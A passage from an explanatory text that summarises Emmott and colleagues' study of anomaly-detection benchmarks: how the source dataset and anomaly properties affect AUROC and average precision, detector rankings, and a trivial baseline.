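For AUROC, the source dataset mattered nearly five times as much as the choice of detector. Emmott and colleagues conclude that the dataset mattered more than the four properties together. Their figures support this for AUROC, but for average precision the four properties mattered more than three times as much as the dataset. These comparisons depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor and which eight detectors they chose.

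Rarity could affect AUROC here because the anomalies were also in the training data. When there are many, a detector can learn to treat them as normal. A one-class split avoids this by training only on normal data, so the figure for rarity does not apply to one-class splits. Discarding benchmarks that failed the test against chance probably also enlarged the effect, because with very few anomalies only a very high score can pass.

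The properties changed the ranking of the detectors as well as their scores. Isolation forest had the best average, equivalent to an AUROC of about 75%. A robust version of kernel density estimation did better than isolation forest when there were no irrelevant features (about 81% against 79%), but worse when there were many (63% against 69%). When the anomalies were tightly clustered, the best detector was one that measures the angles between a point and its neighbours.

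Emmott and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of datasets can change which detector ranks first. When they compared the same detectors on four deliberately chosen datasets from the 19, isolation forest lost its lead. Kernel density estimation had the best AUROC, and LODA, which combines many random one-dimensional projections of the data, had the best average precision. They recommend using as many source datasets as is reasonable, whereas much of the work on one-class image detection compares methods mainly on CIFAR-10.

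Not all anomalies made from class labels are artificial. Frogs among horses are artificial because hardly anyone needs a detector for them, but some class labels mark real targets. One of the 19 datasets describes emails, mostly by how often certain words appear, and its anomalies are spam, which email filters have to catch. No detector beat chance on 36% of the benchmarks made from these emails, compared with 41% overall. The medical datasets also have real targets, since "tumour" and "no tumour" are class labels too.

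Finally, the study tested a detector that only measures an example's distance from the average of the data. Compared with this detector, isolation forest's AUROC was typically only about 11% higher in relative terms, and the two support-vector methods did worse. Emmott and colleagues warn that when every method does well on a benchmark, a trivial rule may also solve it.
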